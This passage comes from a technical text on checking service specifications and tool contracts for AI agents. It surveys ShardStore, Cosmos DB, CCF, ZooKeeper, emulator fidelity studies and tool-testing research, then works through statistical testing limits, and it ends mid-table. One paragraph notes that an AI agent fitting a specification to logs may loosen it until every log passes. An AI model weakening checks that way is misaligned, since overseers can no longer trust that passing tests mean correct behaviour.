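The best-documented example comes from Amazon S3, a file-storage service. S3 keeps customers' data on storage nodes, which are servers with many hard disks. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how Amazon checked ShardStore, the software for a new kind of node. ShardStore is a key-value store, which saves each value under a key and returns it when a program requests that key. In 2021 it held hundreds of petabytes of customer data.

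ShardStore's job is simple to describe, but the program has over 40,000 lines of code. It keeps its index partly in memory and partly on disk, moves data to free up space, serves many requests at once and has to survive power cuts.

For each main component, the team wrote a reference model, a small executable program that serves as the specification. The reference model for the index is a hash table, a lookup table in memory. It accepts the same requests as the real index but has no disk or background jobs, so a reader can easily see that it is correct. The reference models total 450 lines, about 1% of the size of the implementation.

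### A five-operation check by hand

A conformance check generates a random list of operations and runs each one on both the reference model and the real program. After each operation, it compares their replies and then the full contents of their stores. The list includes background jobs such as reclamation, which frees the space left by deleted data. These jobs should never change what the store contains, so in the reference model they do nothing.

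Suppose a much simpler store keeps values in numbered slots on a disk, with an index that records which slot holds each key's value. Reclamation moves values into empty slots, but the programmer forgot to make it update the index.

| Operation | Reply from both programs | Reference model contains | Real store contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put(1, "lamp") | Done | 1: lamp | 1: lamp (slot 0) |
| Put(2, "desk") | Done | 1: lamp, 2: desk | 1: lamp (slot 0), 2: desk (slot 1) |
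| Get(2) | "desk" | 1: lamp, 2: desk | 1: lamp (slot 0), 2: desk (slot 1) |
| Delete(1) | Done | 2: desk | 2: desk (slot 1) |
| Reclaim | Done | 2: desk | Nothing under key 2 |

In the last step, reclamation moves "desk" to slot 0 and clears slot 1, but the index still points to slot 1. All five replies match but the contents do not, so a test that compared only replies would have passed.

The testing tool then shrinks the list by removing operations and running the check again. The check still fails without Get(2), so that operation isn't needed. Removing any one of the other four makes the check pass, because the bug needs a value to lose, an empty slot to move it into and a reclamation. The tool reports those four operations, which describe the bug well. In one real case, the first failing list had 61 operations, including nine crashes and 226 KiB of written data. The tool reduced it to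 six operations, with one crash and two bytes of data.

Amazon runs tens of millions of random lists of operations before each deployment of ShardStore. If keys were chosen entirely at random, many of these tests would be wasted, because a Get would almost never use the same key as an earlier Put. The team therefore biased the keys for Get towards those already in use, and the sizes of reads and writes towards values close to the size of a disk page, where bugs are common. They also tried imitating real customers' traffic, but it made no difference.

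### Crashes and simultaneous requests

The basic check assumes that the program never crashes and handles one request at a time. Bornholt and colleagues test crashes and simultaneous requests separately, because each needs a different definition of correct behaviour.

After a crash, the real store may legitimately have lost recent data, whereas the hash table has lost nothing. ShardStore gives the caller a receipt for each write, which the caller can use to find out whether the data is safely on disk. The crash test adds sudden reboots to the list of operations and checks this condition for each write afterwards:

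receipt showed "on disk" before the crash ⇒ the store returns the same value as the reference model

A later write to the same key may replace the value. The condition alone would allow a store whose receipts never showed "on disk", so the team also requires every receipt to show "on disk" after a normal shutdown.

A developer found one ShardStore bug by running the checks on a planned change before submitting it for review. ShardStore puts the same random identifier at both ends of each block of data so that it can recognise damaged blocks. After a crash cut off the end of one block, ShardStore wrote a new block in the gap. If, by an unlikely coincidence, the first bytes of the new block matched the missing end of the old identifier, the old block looked intact. Reclamation then skipped over the new block and lost it.

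When a service handles simultaneous requests, some bugs appear only when threads run in certain orders. The team used the tool Loom to try every possible order in small, critical pieces of code. Larger tests have too many orders for that, so the team built Shuttle, which samples them at random. Using Loom, the team found a bug that could lose data. A background job had written new data but not yet recorded its location when reclamation ran, found no record of the data and discarded it.

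The team didn't check crashes during simultaneous requests because they had found no effective way to automate those checks. This is a significant gap for retries, since a server can easily crash while handling both a request and its repeat.

### What the checks cost and found

A specification is only useful while it matches what the developers intend. Bornholt and colleagues first wrote reference models in specialised modelling languages, but switched to Rust, the language of ShardStore itself, so that its engineers could maintain them. They also use the models in place of real components in other tests, so a test of the request-handling code, for example, can use the hash table instead of the real index. When engineers add a feature to the index, they often have to add it to the specification too before their own tests will run.

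| Part of the code | Lines |
|---|---|
| Implementation | 44,048 |
| Ordinary tests | 19,540 |
| Reference models | 450 |
| Checks of normal operation | 4,860 |
| Crash checks | 2,661 |
| Concurrency checks | 901 |

The reference models and checks total 8,872 lines, or 20% of the size of the implementation. AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale* says the models and checks add about 13% to the implementation, but that is closer to their share of the whole code base, including tests. By contrast, full proofs of storage systems take 3 to 10 times as much code as the implementation, according to Bornholt and colleagues.

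Two specialists worked on the project full-time for nine months, and a third joined for three months. At the time of the paper, engineers with no background in formal methods had made the most recent edits to 18% of the test code.

The checks kept 16 problems out of production. Five concerned normal operation, five concerned crashes and six concerned simultaneous requests. Most could have lost or corrupted data. Two of the 16, according to the team's descriptions, were in the reference models rather than in ShardStore, including the one whose failing test shrank from 61 operations to six. Even a 450-line specification can be wrong, and a conformance check shows only that the implementation and the specification disagree, not which one is wrong.

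The checks also missed at least one bug. An engineer had added a cache, and every test used such a large cache that the code for handling a missing entry hardly ever ran. A human reviewer found the bug in that code. When the team made the cache smaller, the tests found it too. The team now measures which parts of the code the tests reach.

### A specification from the customer's side

The ShardStore models describe internal components that no customer uses directly. *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+* (Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe, 2022) instead specifies only what a customer can observe. Cosmos DB is a Microsoft database with five consistency levels. TLA+ is a mathematical language for describing the states a system can be in and the steps between them. A program called a model checker can search those states for violations of a stated property.

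The specification treats the database as a list of writes with two markers, r and c. Every write up to r is on all copies of the data. Every write up to c is on a majority of copies worldwide and can't be lost, so r ≤ c. At the strongest consistency level, a read returns the latest value at or before c. At the weakest, a read returns either the latest value at or before r or any newer value, and the choice can differ between reads.

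For one of the intermediate levels, called "consistent prefix", Microsoft promised in its documentation that reads never returned writes out of order. If a program wrote A, B and C in that order, a reader should never get A then C, or B then A then C. Hackett and colleagues found that both were possible.

The first case is trivial. A reader gets A, someone writes B and C, and the reader gets C. The second needs several copies of the data. At this level, a write succeeds once a majority of the copies in one region have it, and a read goes to any single copy:

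| Step | Copies involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write A | 1, 2 and 3 | Success |
| Write B | 1, 4 and 5 | Success |
| Read | 5 | B |
| Read | 2 | A |

For single reads and writes, consistent prefix was therefore no stronger than eventual consistency. A scaffold developer who had copied the documented guarantee into a contract could have used that false premise to prove that a refund total never appears to fall.

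Microsoft rewrote the description of consistent prefix after the specification exposed a false statement in it. Hackett and colleagues also questioned a list of 13 statements about what customers should expect in different regions, because 12 of them distinguished only between the two equivalent levels. Microsoft confirmed that the levels are equivalent for single reads and writes, but kept the list because they differ for transactions, which the specification doesn't cover.

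Hackett and colleagues also used the specification to explain a 28-day outage in another Azure service. One server saved the details of a task in Cosmos DB and put a message in a queue. A second server picked up the message but could not find the details. The original investigation attributed this to a change in network delay. The database was set to "session" consistency, which guarantees that a program can read its own writes only if its requests carry the same session token. The two servers had separate tokens, so the design had always been wrong, and the longer delay exposed the error. When Hackett and colleagues added the token to the message in their model, the error disappeared. An agent has the same problem if one tool saves a refund and another looks it up in a separate session.

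This work took two person-months and 390 lines. It took so little effort partly because the specification isn't connected to the database's code. The team relied on Rowe, an engineer on Cosmos DB, to correct their mistakes. An earlier draft wrongly treated strongly consistent writes as happening all at once, and the team found the error only by talking to Rowe.

### Checking recorded runs

Trace validation connects an implementation to its specification. Engineers make the real program log its important steps, and a checker determines whether the specification allows a run that fits the log. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the software behind Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger, a tamper-proof record store. Several servers hold copies of the ledger and must agree on its contents, even if some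 crash.

A log never contains everything, so many different runs may fit it. If T is the set of runs that fit the log and S is the set that the specification allows, the log passes when

T ∩ S ≠ ∅

The check only requires at least one run to be in both sets, so it can miss errors that don't change the values engineers chose to log. Suppose the shop logs the refund total after each call but not the order's price. If its software wrongly removes the lamp from order 1041, the log looks the same as for a correct refund, and the software passes the check.

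The team added 15 logging statements to the code that keeps the servers in agreement. Getting most of the logs to pass took about two engineer-months, because the team had to extend the model checker and work out whether each failure came from the code, the specification or the logging. Across the whole project, including ordinary model checking, they found six serious bugs before any affected customers.

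One of the bugs appeared when a log didn't match the specification. The lead server keeps a number for each other server showing how much of the ledger that server has confirmed. In the specification, this number stayed the same after a negative reply, but the real code could lower it. The team changed one line of the specification to match the code and ran a simulation, which produced a 34-step sequence in which the lead server treated records as final too early. Existing tests had already triggered another of the bugs, but their pass conditions were too weak to detect it. Trace validation caught that bug because it compares every logged step with the specification.

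Howard and colleagues also wrote a 375-line specification of what customers can observe, and checked it using only calls to the public API. This took about one engineer-week. In four seconds, the model checker found that a read-only request could return old data if it reached a server that had just stopped being the leader. The documentation had been ambiguous about this. The team left the behaviour as it was because most applications can tolerate it, but a developer can now write a contract that includes it.

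### When one step in the specification is two in the code

A specification can also be too simple to expose a bug. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies ZooKeeper, which many companies use to coordinate groups of servers. It identifies three common gaps between specifications and code: the specification treats a step as indivisible when the code does not, ignores that threads run at the same time, or leaves out steps.

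For example, when a new ZooKeeper leader takes over, each of the other servers must record the leader's term number and history of changes. The specification treated this as one step. The code recorded the number first and the history afterwards, so a crash in between left a server with a new number and an old history, which could lead to data loss. The refund contract has the same weakness if it treats paying the customer and updating the ledger as one step.

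Adding such details everywhere would give the model checker too many states to explore. Ouyang and colleagues therefore described only the part under study in detail and simplified the rest, which took 8 to 40 hours for each new version of the specification. They found six severe bugs, each in under two minutes, and needed the extra detail to find five of them. They then tested four proposed repairs, all of which still broke a rule. Their own solution no longer requires both updates to happen at once, but the server must save the history first.

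Ouyang and colleagues connected the specification to the code by generating runs from the specification and making ZooKeeper repeat them. This is useful for confirming a bug, but it tests whether the code can do what the specification allows. To use the specification as a contract in a proof about an agent, we need the reverse: everything the code does must be allowed by the specification. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their check can miss behaviour that exists only in the code.

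| Check | Where each run comes from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ShardStore's conformance checks | Random operations on both programs | States the operations never reach |
| Trace validation | Logs of the real program | Runs nobody recorded and facts nobody logged |
| ZooKeeper replay | The specification | Behaviour that exists only in the code |

### Current practice

AWS now uses most of these methods. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* reports that many AWS engineers found TLA+ hard to learn, so the company also adopted P, a language whose designs look more like ordinary code. The S3 team used P to check the design for its 2020 move to strong consistency and removed several bugs early. Other teams run whole distributed systems in a simulator that controls timing and message order, or deliberately cause failures in working systems. Amazon ran 733 such failure experiments on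 its shopping site before its 2024 Prime Day sale.

A correct design can still have a faulty implementation. According to the P project's *PObserve* page, AWS teams kept asking how to connect their specifications to the code that customers use. PObserve, built in 2023, uses a form of trace validation to check logs from tests and live services against P specifications. It has not closed the gap between code and model, which Brooker (2024), in *Fifteen Years of TLA+*, still listed as a problem for the future. Other groups are working on this too. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) applies trace checking to Kubernetes, which runs programs across shared groups of machines. *OmniLink* (2026) checks programs that do many things at once, and reports a failure if the program, its logging and the specification are inconsistent.

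Specifications are also quickly becoming easier to write. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write TLA+ specifications for 48 open-source systems. Specifying a single system had previously taken members of the team months. The agents also ran the model checker and reproduced each violation in the real code, and found 249 bugs. The team had reported 89 of them, and developers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

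An agent that has to make a specification match a set of logs may loosen the specification until all the logs pass. Cheng and colleagues counter this by also requiring the specification to rule out invalid states. But a specification drawn from code may still describe what the program does rather than what its owner promised. In MongoDB, a database, Specula found that one configuration can report a change as committed before it is safely on disk, and weakened the rule to allow this. That was correct because the developers had chosen this behavior deliberately. If it had been a mistake, the same reasoning could have made a bug part of the specification.

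### What an agent's developers can rely on

If an agent stores customers' receipts in S3, Amazon's work on ShardStore, the software that runs on S3's storage nodes, makes it less likely that a disk failure or a badly timed background job will lose one. That work doesn't show that S3 as a whole behaves as documented, because ShardStore is only one of the more than 300 services that AWS says make up S3. For example, a correct storage node will still return an old receipt if another service requests the wrong version.

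The owner also chooses which properties to check. Bornholt and colleagues concentrated on keeping data safe and consistent, and left availability and speed to other tests. In 2021, they were still working on checks for the code that interprets requests, routes them and applies business rules. In an agent's tool, that code is the most likely to ignore a misspelled parameter or return a misleading error. Checks on data storage would not catch the shop's software paying a refund twice, because a reliable database would correctly store both payments.

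Customers can rarely examine the checks themselves. The specifications for Cosmos DB and the Confidential Consortium Framework are public, but ShardStore's reference models are in Amazon's internal code, and most companies publish nothing similar. Even when a company truthfully says it uses formal methods, customers may still not know whether they can safely repeat a refund call.

### The case for publishing executable specifications

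Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, argue that specifications should be executable as test oracles, which means that a computer can take some observed behaviour and determine whether the specification allows it. Prose can't do this, and it is easy to write a paragraph without noticing a case it leaves open. An oracle doesn't have to be in a special language. For the refund tool, it could be a few lines of Python:

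```
def allowed(before, amount, after, reply):
    valid = 0 < amount <= before.price - before.refunded
    paid = after.refunded == before.refunded + amount
    unpaid = after.refunded == before.refunded
    return (after.price == before.price
            and ((reply.confirmed and valid and paid)
                 or (not reply.confirmed and unpaid)))
```

This function returns False if the shop removes the lamp, confirms a refund it never paid, pays a refund but reports a failure, or refunds more than the price. It lets the shop decline any request, since a payment company may refuse even a valid one. It doesn't cover lost replies, repeated requests, other orders or an employee who refunds the same order at the same time. The shop's developers would have to decide what should happen in each case, and Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod consider this kind of clarification perhaps the most important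 benefit.

If the shop published the function, an agent's developers could use it as the contract in their proof instead of piecing one together from reference pages. They could also run it on records of test calls and compare the old and new versions whenever the shop changed its rules. They could also find mistakes before release, as the team behind the failed Azure service could have done with the Cosmos DB specification.

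Providers have reasons to hesitate. Someone has to write the specification and keep it up to date, although the projects above suggest this takes weeks or months rather than years. A precise specification also makes violations easier to prove, and customers may object to changes that vague documentation would have allowed. A detailed one could show competitors or attackers how the service works. The provider also has to pay for work that largely benefits its customers. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod describe a similar problem with shared technology such as programming languages, where many companies would gain from a better specification but none has enough reason to pay for it.

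A provider can make this checking easier by promising less. The refund specification needn't mention the payment company, the database or how quickly the money arrives. It could allow get_order to return old totals, as long as each reply includes a version number. A weak specification that the service always satisfies is more useful in a proof than a strong one that it sometimes violates.

Customers would still need evidence that the live service matches the published specification. AWS has gone further than most with Cedar, its language for writing access rules. Brooker and Desai explain that the team proved security properties of a version written in Dafny, then tested the faster Rust version against it. AWS published the code for both versions and the test procedures, so users can repeat the comparison. Customers of a hosted refund service could run the specification on their own machines,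 but they would have to test the service through its API because they would not have its code.

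## What an outsider can learn by testing a tool

An agent's developers rarely have a tool's code, but they can send it requests and compare what happens with what they expected. Many already have an emulator, whose responses serve as precise expectations. An emulator accepts the same requests as the remote service it imitates but runs on the developer's own computer, so tests are quick and free and can't damage anything.

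An emulator is a runnable specification of how a service should behave. Given stored data and a request, it produces a reply and new stored data, and developers who rely on it assume the real service would do the same.

### How closely emulators match 255 cloud APIs

Mazhar (2024), in *Understanding and Improving the Fidelity of Local Developer Testing for Cloud-Based Software*, tested this assumption for five storage and database services. Azurite, Microsoft's own emulator, imitates three Azure cloud services. LocalStack, made by another company, imitates Amazon's S3 and DynamoDB.

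Mazhar's testing program starts from ordinary parameter values and varies them within the limits in each service's machine-readable specification. It sends the same sequence of calls to the emulator and the real service, and compares their status codes and error messages. It also compares the stored data before and after each call. Here, "API" means a single operation, such as deleting a file.

| Service | APIs that behaved differently on the emulator |
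|---|---|
| Amazon DynamoDB | 27 of 53 (51%) |
| Azure Blob | 31 of 72 (43%) |
| Amazon S3 | 33 of 97 (34%) |
| Azure Queue | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Azure Table | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| All five | 94 of 255 (37%) |

The 94 APIs had 98 discrepancies between the emulator and the real service. In 45, the emulator rejected a call that the real service accepts, which wastes a developer's time. In 35, it accepted a call that the real service rejects, so faulty code could pass its tests. The other 18 mostly made debugging harder, for example through a less helpful error message.

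About a third of the discrepancies were features that the emulator's developers had not built yet, so the 37% is not the share of APIs with false documentation. But 53 of the 98 discrepancies came from gaps in the providers' specifications. Azure Blob's specification, for instance, limits the values of only 63 of its 107 parameters, so the emulator's developers had to guess the limits on the rest, as would a developer writing a contract from the same specification.

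In two cases the emulator behaved correctly and the real service did not. In one, Mazhar requested a file lock far longer than the 15 to 60 seconds Azure's documentation allows. Azurite, the emulator, rejected the value, but the real service returned an internal server error.

Seven discrepancies did not show up in the replies. For example, when asked to restore a deleted container (a folder for files), Azurite and Azure sent the same response, but Azurite had created a new, empty container. Anyone testing a tool from outside therefore needs to read the data back after each call.

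The emulators' own tests had missed many of these problems. The developers listed 37 of the 94 APIs as fully supported, and 22 of those had passed all five kinds of test that LocalStack uses.

Mazhar also ran the existing tests of ten open-source projects on both the emulators and the real services. Of the 893 tests that call a cloud service, 100 gave different results, and 96 of those passed on the emulator but failed on the real service. Most of the 100 came from Microsoft's DurableTask, where 79 of 101 tests were affected. One of its tests deletes a container and creates another with the same name. Azurite, the emulator, finishes the deletion before it replies, but Azure replies first and deletes later, so creating the new container fails for a while. A contract saying that the name is free once the delete call returns would therefore hold only for the emulator.

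The ten projects used only 43 of the 105 Azure APIs, and 12 of those 43 behaved differently. As with inconsistent tool descriptions, checking the few operations the agent needs is more useful to a developer than an overall rate.

### Emulators learned from documentation

People write most cloud emulators by hand and struggle to keep up with the cloud companies. Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators*, found that Moto, the software underneath LocalStack, covered 177 of the 571 operations in Amazon's virtual-machine service and 5 of the 45 in its network firewall. They propose having a language model write the emulator from the provider's documentation.

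The model first describes each kind of resource as a state machine, which consists of some stored values and the operations that change them. It has to use a small language with only four basic steps: read a value, write a value, assert a condition, or call an operation on another resource. The paper's example is a public internet address that a customer can attach to a network interface:

| Operation | Condition | Effect |
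|---|---|---|
| Create | None | Stores the region and marks the address as assigned |
| Attach | The address and the interface are in the same region | Links the two |
| Delete | No interface is attached | Marks the address as idle |

A state machine of this kind is almost a tool contract already, because its conditions are preconditions and its effects are postconditions. A single hand-written program then runs all the state machines as an emulator. The language is so limited that simple checks can catch some of the model's mistakes. For example, an operation that only describes a resource must not write any values, which is a frame condition.

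The method then compares the emulator with the live cloud. It draws its test sequences from the conditions because random calls would be inefficient. For the delete operation, one sequence deletes an unattached address and another tries to delete an attached one. Each sequence that should fail breaks exactly one condition, so if the cloud and the emulator disagree, that condition is the first thing to check.

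A language model then determines whether the state machine misrepresents the documentation or the documentation misdescribes the cloud, and in both cases changes the emulator to match the cloud. The distinction matters more to people who use proofs, because an error in the documentation is probably also in the contracts that other developers copied from it. The mismatch could also come from a bug in the service, like Azure's handling of long locks. If the emulator copies the bug, it becomes wrong once the provider fixes it.

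Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers can create private networks and connect them to the internet through a gateway. AWS refuses to delete a network that still has a gateway and returns the error "DependencyViolation". Bhatnagar and colleagues report that the existing hand-written emulator deletes the network anyway. An agent that cleans up unused networks could pass every test on that emulator and then leave the networks in place on AWS.

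In a learned emulator, "no gateway is attached" would be a condition of the delete operation, and one test would try the delete with a gateway attached. But if the model had overlooked this condition in the documentation, no test would check it. The method also searches for missing conditions, but Bhatnagar and colleagues don't claim it finds them all.

The prototype used Gemini 2.5 Pro and covered all 45 firewall operations, though not necessarily correctly. Its responses matched the real cloud's on 11 of 12 test sequences. When the same model wrote an emulator directly as ordinary code, only 3 matched. That version also failed to check for gateways before deleting a network, and it reported success when asked to start a machine that was already running.

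Twelve sequences are too few to estimate accuracy, but the gap between 11 and 3 is large enough to suggest that the restricted language helps. These results predate the comparison with the cloud, which the paper reports brought significant improvements but gives no figures for.

Alchemy's *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* describes a similar process that starts from tests instead of documentation. Alchemy makes software for setting up cloud services. Its AI agents write tests that pass on live AWS, run them on an emulator and repair the emulator whenever one fails. They may never loosen a test to make the emulator pass. The emulator now passes 396 tests and covers 219 kinds of resource. This is a sensible way to build an emulator, but the 396 passes can't be used to estimate how often it would be right on other calls, because the agents kept repairing it until those tests passed.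 That estimate would take tests the agents had not used for repairs.

### Comparing independent implementations

An outsider can check programs that follow the same specification by comparing their answers. Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger), has 11 major client programs written by separate teams. Clients of the same kind should give equivalent answers to the same request, but they don't always. Etherscan, a website for looking up transactions, once displayed a transfer of 0.01 ether as 0.1 because it relied on a faulty client.

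Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Meet Reality*, built a program called APIDiffer to find such errors. It works in three steps:

1. It generates requests from the official specification. Some break the rules on purpose. Others are valid in form, and half of all the requests also contain real values from the blockchain, because a request about a random account would usually test only the "not found" message.
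2. It sends each request to the 30 nodes (members) of a private test network, all of which run on one desktop computer. Each node runs a different pairing of the five clients that execute transactions with the six that reach agreement on them.
3. It filters the differences. A language model reads the specification and labels each field of the reply as one that must match, such as an account balance, one that may differ, or one that must differ, such as a node's own identifier. The model also judges whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing.

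The team found 72 bugs in 14 rounds over eight months, with at least one in each of the 11 clients. Developers confirmed 65 and had fixed 53 by the time of the paper. They declined to fix seven of the confirmed bugs because the operation was obsolete or they considered the difference acceptable. In the largest group, 33 bugs, the client failed to provide something in the specification, such as a field in a reply.

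Three of the bugs were in the specifications. One specification required a list of 32 items, but the network's rules require 33. APIDiffer built its requests from the specification, so the clients rejected every one. The clients agreed with each other, but a developer who had copied the specification into a contract would have written a false precondition.

The clients exposed that error because they followed the network's rules rather than the faulty specification. Kamba and Sannai point out in *SPECA* that comparing implementations reveals little when all of them share the same misreading of an ambiguous requirement. Most agent tools pose a more basic problem because they have only one implementation. The shop, for example, has a single refund service, so a developer has nothing to compare it with.

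### Tests written from documentation

One answer is to generate the second implementation. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, do this for software libraries. Their program has a language model read the documentation of a function and write tests for the behaviour it describes. If the real code fails any of them, the model also writes a new version of the function from the documentation alone, and CASCADE runs the same tests on that:

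| Real code | Code written from the documentation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The code and the documentation agree |
| Fails | Passes | The code and the documentation disagree |
| Fails | Fails | The test is wrong |
| Passes | Fails | The new code is wrong |

CASCADE reports an inconsistency only if at least one test falls in the second row and none fall in the last. In one widely used Java library, for example, the documentation said a function ignored capitalization when checking how a text begins. A test based on this would check that "HELLO World!" begins with "hell". The real function fails that test because it is case-sensitive, while a function written from the documentation passes.

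The team collected 71 functions whose developers had later corrected the documentation, along with the corrected versions. CASCADE found 15 of the 71 inconsistencies (a recall of 21%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the corrected versions, so its precision, the share of reports that are right, was 88%. The team then expanded the collection to 814 by adding functions whose documentation was presumably correct. Over the whole collection, CASCADE made 31 false reports, and its precision fell to 33% (15 of 46 reports).

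Results on current software were similar. In the nine projects where CASCADE found at least one real inconsistency, 30 of its 74 reports were right. The team considered 13 of these serious enough to raise with the projects, which have since fixed 10. These runs used an older and cheaper model. Including projects where every report was false would lower the precision.

Kiecker and colleagues avoid false reports because developers stop using tools that waste their time. Someone checking a contract for a proof should probably accept more false reports in order to miss fewer inconsistencies. Without the second implementation, CASCADE found 41 of the inconsistencies and made 27 false reports. A developer whose proof depends on two tools has time to investigate a few false reports, but a missed inconsistency leaves the proof with a false premise.

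The same approach could work for a remote tool, because running the tests requires only the ability to call it. Vague documentation would still be a problem. Both false reports on the corrected functions occurred because the test and the new code were based on the same wrong guess about something the documentation left open.

Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025), in *ToolFuzz*, test tools through an agent instead. ToolFuzz looks for two kinds of failure:

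- **Crashes.** It first calls the tool directly with varied inputs until one causes an error. A language model then writes an ordinary user request that should lead to that input, and ToolFuzz checks whether the agent really triggers the error.
- **Wrong answers.** It asks for the same thing in several ways, such as "Find grocery store near San Jose" and "Find supermarket near SJ USA". It reports a problem if the agent makes different calls, the tool returns different results, and the answer also conflicts with what a language model expected.

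The team tested ToolFuzz on 32 tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and on 35 tools of their own. ToolFuzz flagged 1,156 requests as getting wrong answers. The team checked them all by hand and found that 622 were real failures and 534 were false alarms. Asking GPT-4o to invent difficult requests turned up at most 15 real failures.

In one real failure, an agent was asked to find cancer papers from 2020 in PubMed, a database of medical papers. It added "2020" to its search terms and received a paper from 2024. PubMed has a special syntax for dates, but the tool's description left it out. Once the team added the syntax to the description, the agent found papers from the right year.

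This repair is useful, but the PubMed tool had not violated its contract, because its description didn't rule out that result. A wrong answer in ToolFuzz can come from the tool, the description or the model, and the models used were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. The crashes are more relevant to a proof because they can reveal preconditions missing from the contract, such as an undocumented limit on query length.

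People still need to check the results when language models judge them. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, a September 2026 audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, tested 63 tools automatically but reported results for only 15. Two of its authors had reviewed the 198 test cases for those 15 tools by hand.

### How many tests a complete check would need

A single failed test shows that a contract is false, but showing that it is true is much harder because a service can have hidden states in which it behaves differently. *Is My RPC Response Reliable?* (2026) notes that many reported bugs in blockchain clients appear only in particular contexts. Its testing program, which generates calls to suit the context, found six new bugs in major Ethereum clients.

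To find out how many tests would rule out every such bug, suppose a service has a finite number of states and accepts k different inputs. The contract describes some of the states, and the real service has at most m more. The hidden states could work like a combination lock. The service behaves correctly until it receives one particular sequence of m calls, each of which moves it to the next hidden state, and then it mishandles the next call. For every possible sequence of m + 1 calls, there could be a service that fails on that sequence and no other. A complete set of tests therefore has to include all of them, and there are

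k × k × … × k = k^(m+1)

The lock could begin at any state in the contract, so the tests have to try all these sequences from each one. With ten possible inputs, the numbers for a single starting state are:

| Hidden states | Sequences to try | Minimum time at one call per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 12 days |
| 10 | 100,000,000,000 | 3,200 years |

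The times are minimums because they assume that the sequences overlap as much as possible. Ten inputs is also very few, since a refund on a $40 order can be any of 4,000 amounts in whole cents. With that many inputs, even one hidden state would mean 16 million sequences.

Testers can reduce k by grouping inputs, for example into amounts below, equal to and above what remains of the order's price. Bhatnagar and colleagues do this when they derive tests from conditions. But this grouping assumes that the service treats all the amounts in a group alike, and an outsider can't confirm that without the code.

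If nobody knows an upper bound on m, no finite set of tests is enough. If the longest test has 1,000 calls, a service that counts calls and makes its first mistake on call 1,001 would pass every test. Real services do keep track of usage in this way. For example, monday.com stops storing responses for retries once a storage budget is used up. A service's owner can look for such counters in the code, or start the program just below a limit and compare it with a reference model, but an outsider has to guess that the limit exists.

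These numbers apply only if the goal is to guarantee that no bug remains. A short sequence of operations can trigger many real bugs, like the four that exposed the faulty reclamation job in the earlier storage example, so a modest set of tests can still find a lot of bugs.

### What 1,000 successful calls show

Statistics offer a weaker guarantee for far fewer calls. If a tool fails on a fraction p of calls and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 calls is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%:

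0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05

After 1,000 calls without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. This means that if the true rate were higher than 0.3%, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a failure. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of calls, so showing that a tool fails at most once in a million calls takes about three million calls without a failure.

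A limit of 0.3% still allows three faulty refunds in every 1,000. It holds only if the calls are independent. If a tester sends 1,000 requests in ten minutes and the same server answers them all, the tester learns little about the other servers or about busier times of day. The limit applies to the tool as it was during the test and may no longer hold after an update.

For a proof, the most serious problem is the choice of calls. Let D(x) be the share of test calls that were call x, and f(x) the chance that the tool fails on it. Here x includes the state of the order as well as the arguments. The test limits only the average:

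Σ D(x) × f(x) ≤ 0.3%

To prove that a tool works whatever the model requests, we must show that f(x), the probability that the tool fails on call x, is zero for every call the scaffold allows. A tiny average failure rate is not enough, because the tool could still always fail on some rare call.

Suppose the refund service has a bug that sends the full refund to each card when a customer has paid for an order with two cards. If such orders make up 0.1% of the test calls, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 calls include none of them. Once the shop starts using the agent, a customer who has discovered the bug places only two-card orders and asks for refunds, so the agent's failure rate with that customer is 100%. The statistical limit was correct for the mix of calls in the test, but it doesn't apply to this customer's calls.

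The limit partly carries over if real use isn't too different from the test. If no call is more than c times as common in real use as it was in the test, the failure rate in real use is at most c × 0.3%. With c = 10, that is 3%. In the two-card example, c is 1,000, so the formula gives 300%, which is no limit. When the model may choose any call, rare calls can become common, and c can be as large as 1 divided by the rarest call's share of the test.

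A scaffold can limit this problem by restricting which calls the model can make. Suppose it allows only ten different calls, and the developers test each one 1,000 times without a failure. They can then be 95% confident that none of the ten fails more than about 0.5% of the time, so the model can't raise the failure rate above that by choosing among them. This limit is higher than the 0.3% for a single call because any of the ten tests could have missed a higher failure rate by chance. It holds only if the orders are in the same range of states as in the test, and the model's earlier calls can change those states.

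### Testing a tool that moves money

For storage services, cost is a minor obstacle. Mazhar ran the 189 Azure tests of Microsoft's Orleans framework 500 times for $74.50, or about 15 cents a run. Refunds are harder to test because each test needs a real order and a real payment, the payment company may keep its fees, and the shop's software may email a customer or notify the warehouse. Some of these effects cannot be undone. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a service accepts in a given time, also make a million calls impractical. Alchemy lists rate limits among the drawbacks of live testing, along with waiting for changes to spread and forgetting to delete test resources.

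Payment companies offer sandboxes for this reason, but a sandbox is another emulator and can differ from the real service. Checkout.com's sandbox, for example, keeps idempotency keys for a different length of time than its live service. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator* uses a language model to generate the tool's replies, so developers can test agents without risky live calls. These tests can reveal mistakes in the agent, but they provide no evidence about the real tool.

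Since outsiders can afford only a few live calls, they should aim them at the statements that the proof takes from the contracts. For the refund rule, a developer could place one real order and try the following:

| Statement in the proof | Live test | Divergence it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| t_seen = t | Refund $1, then call get_order every second for a minute | Lookups return an old total |
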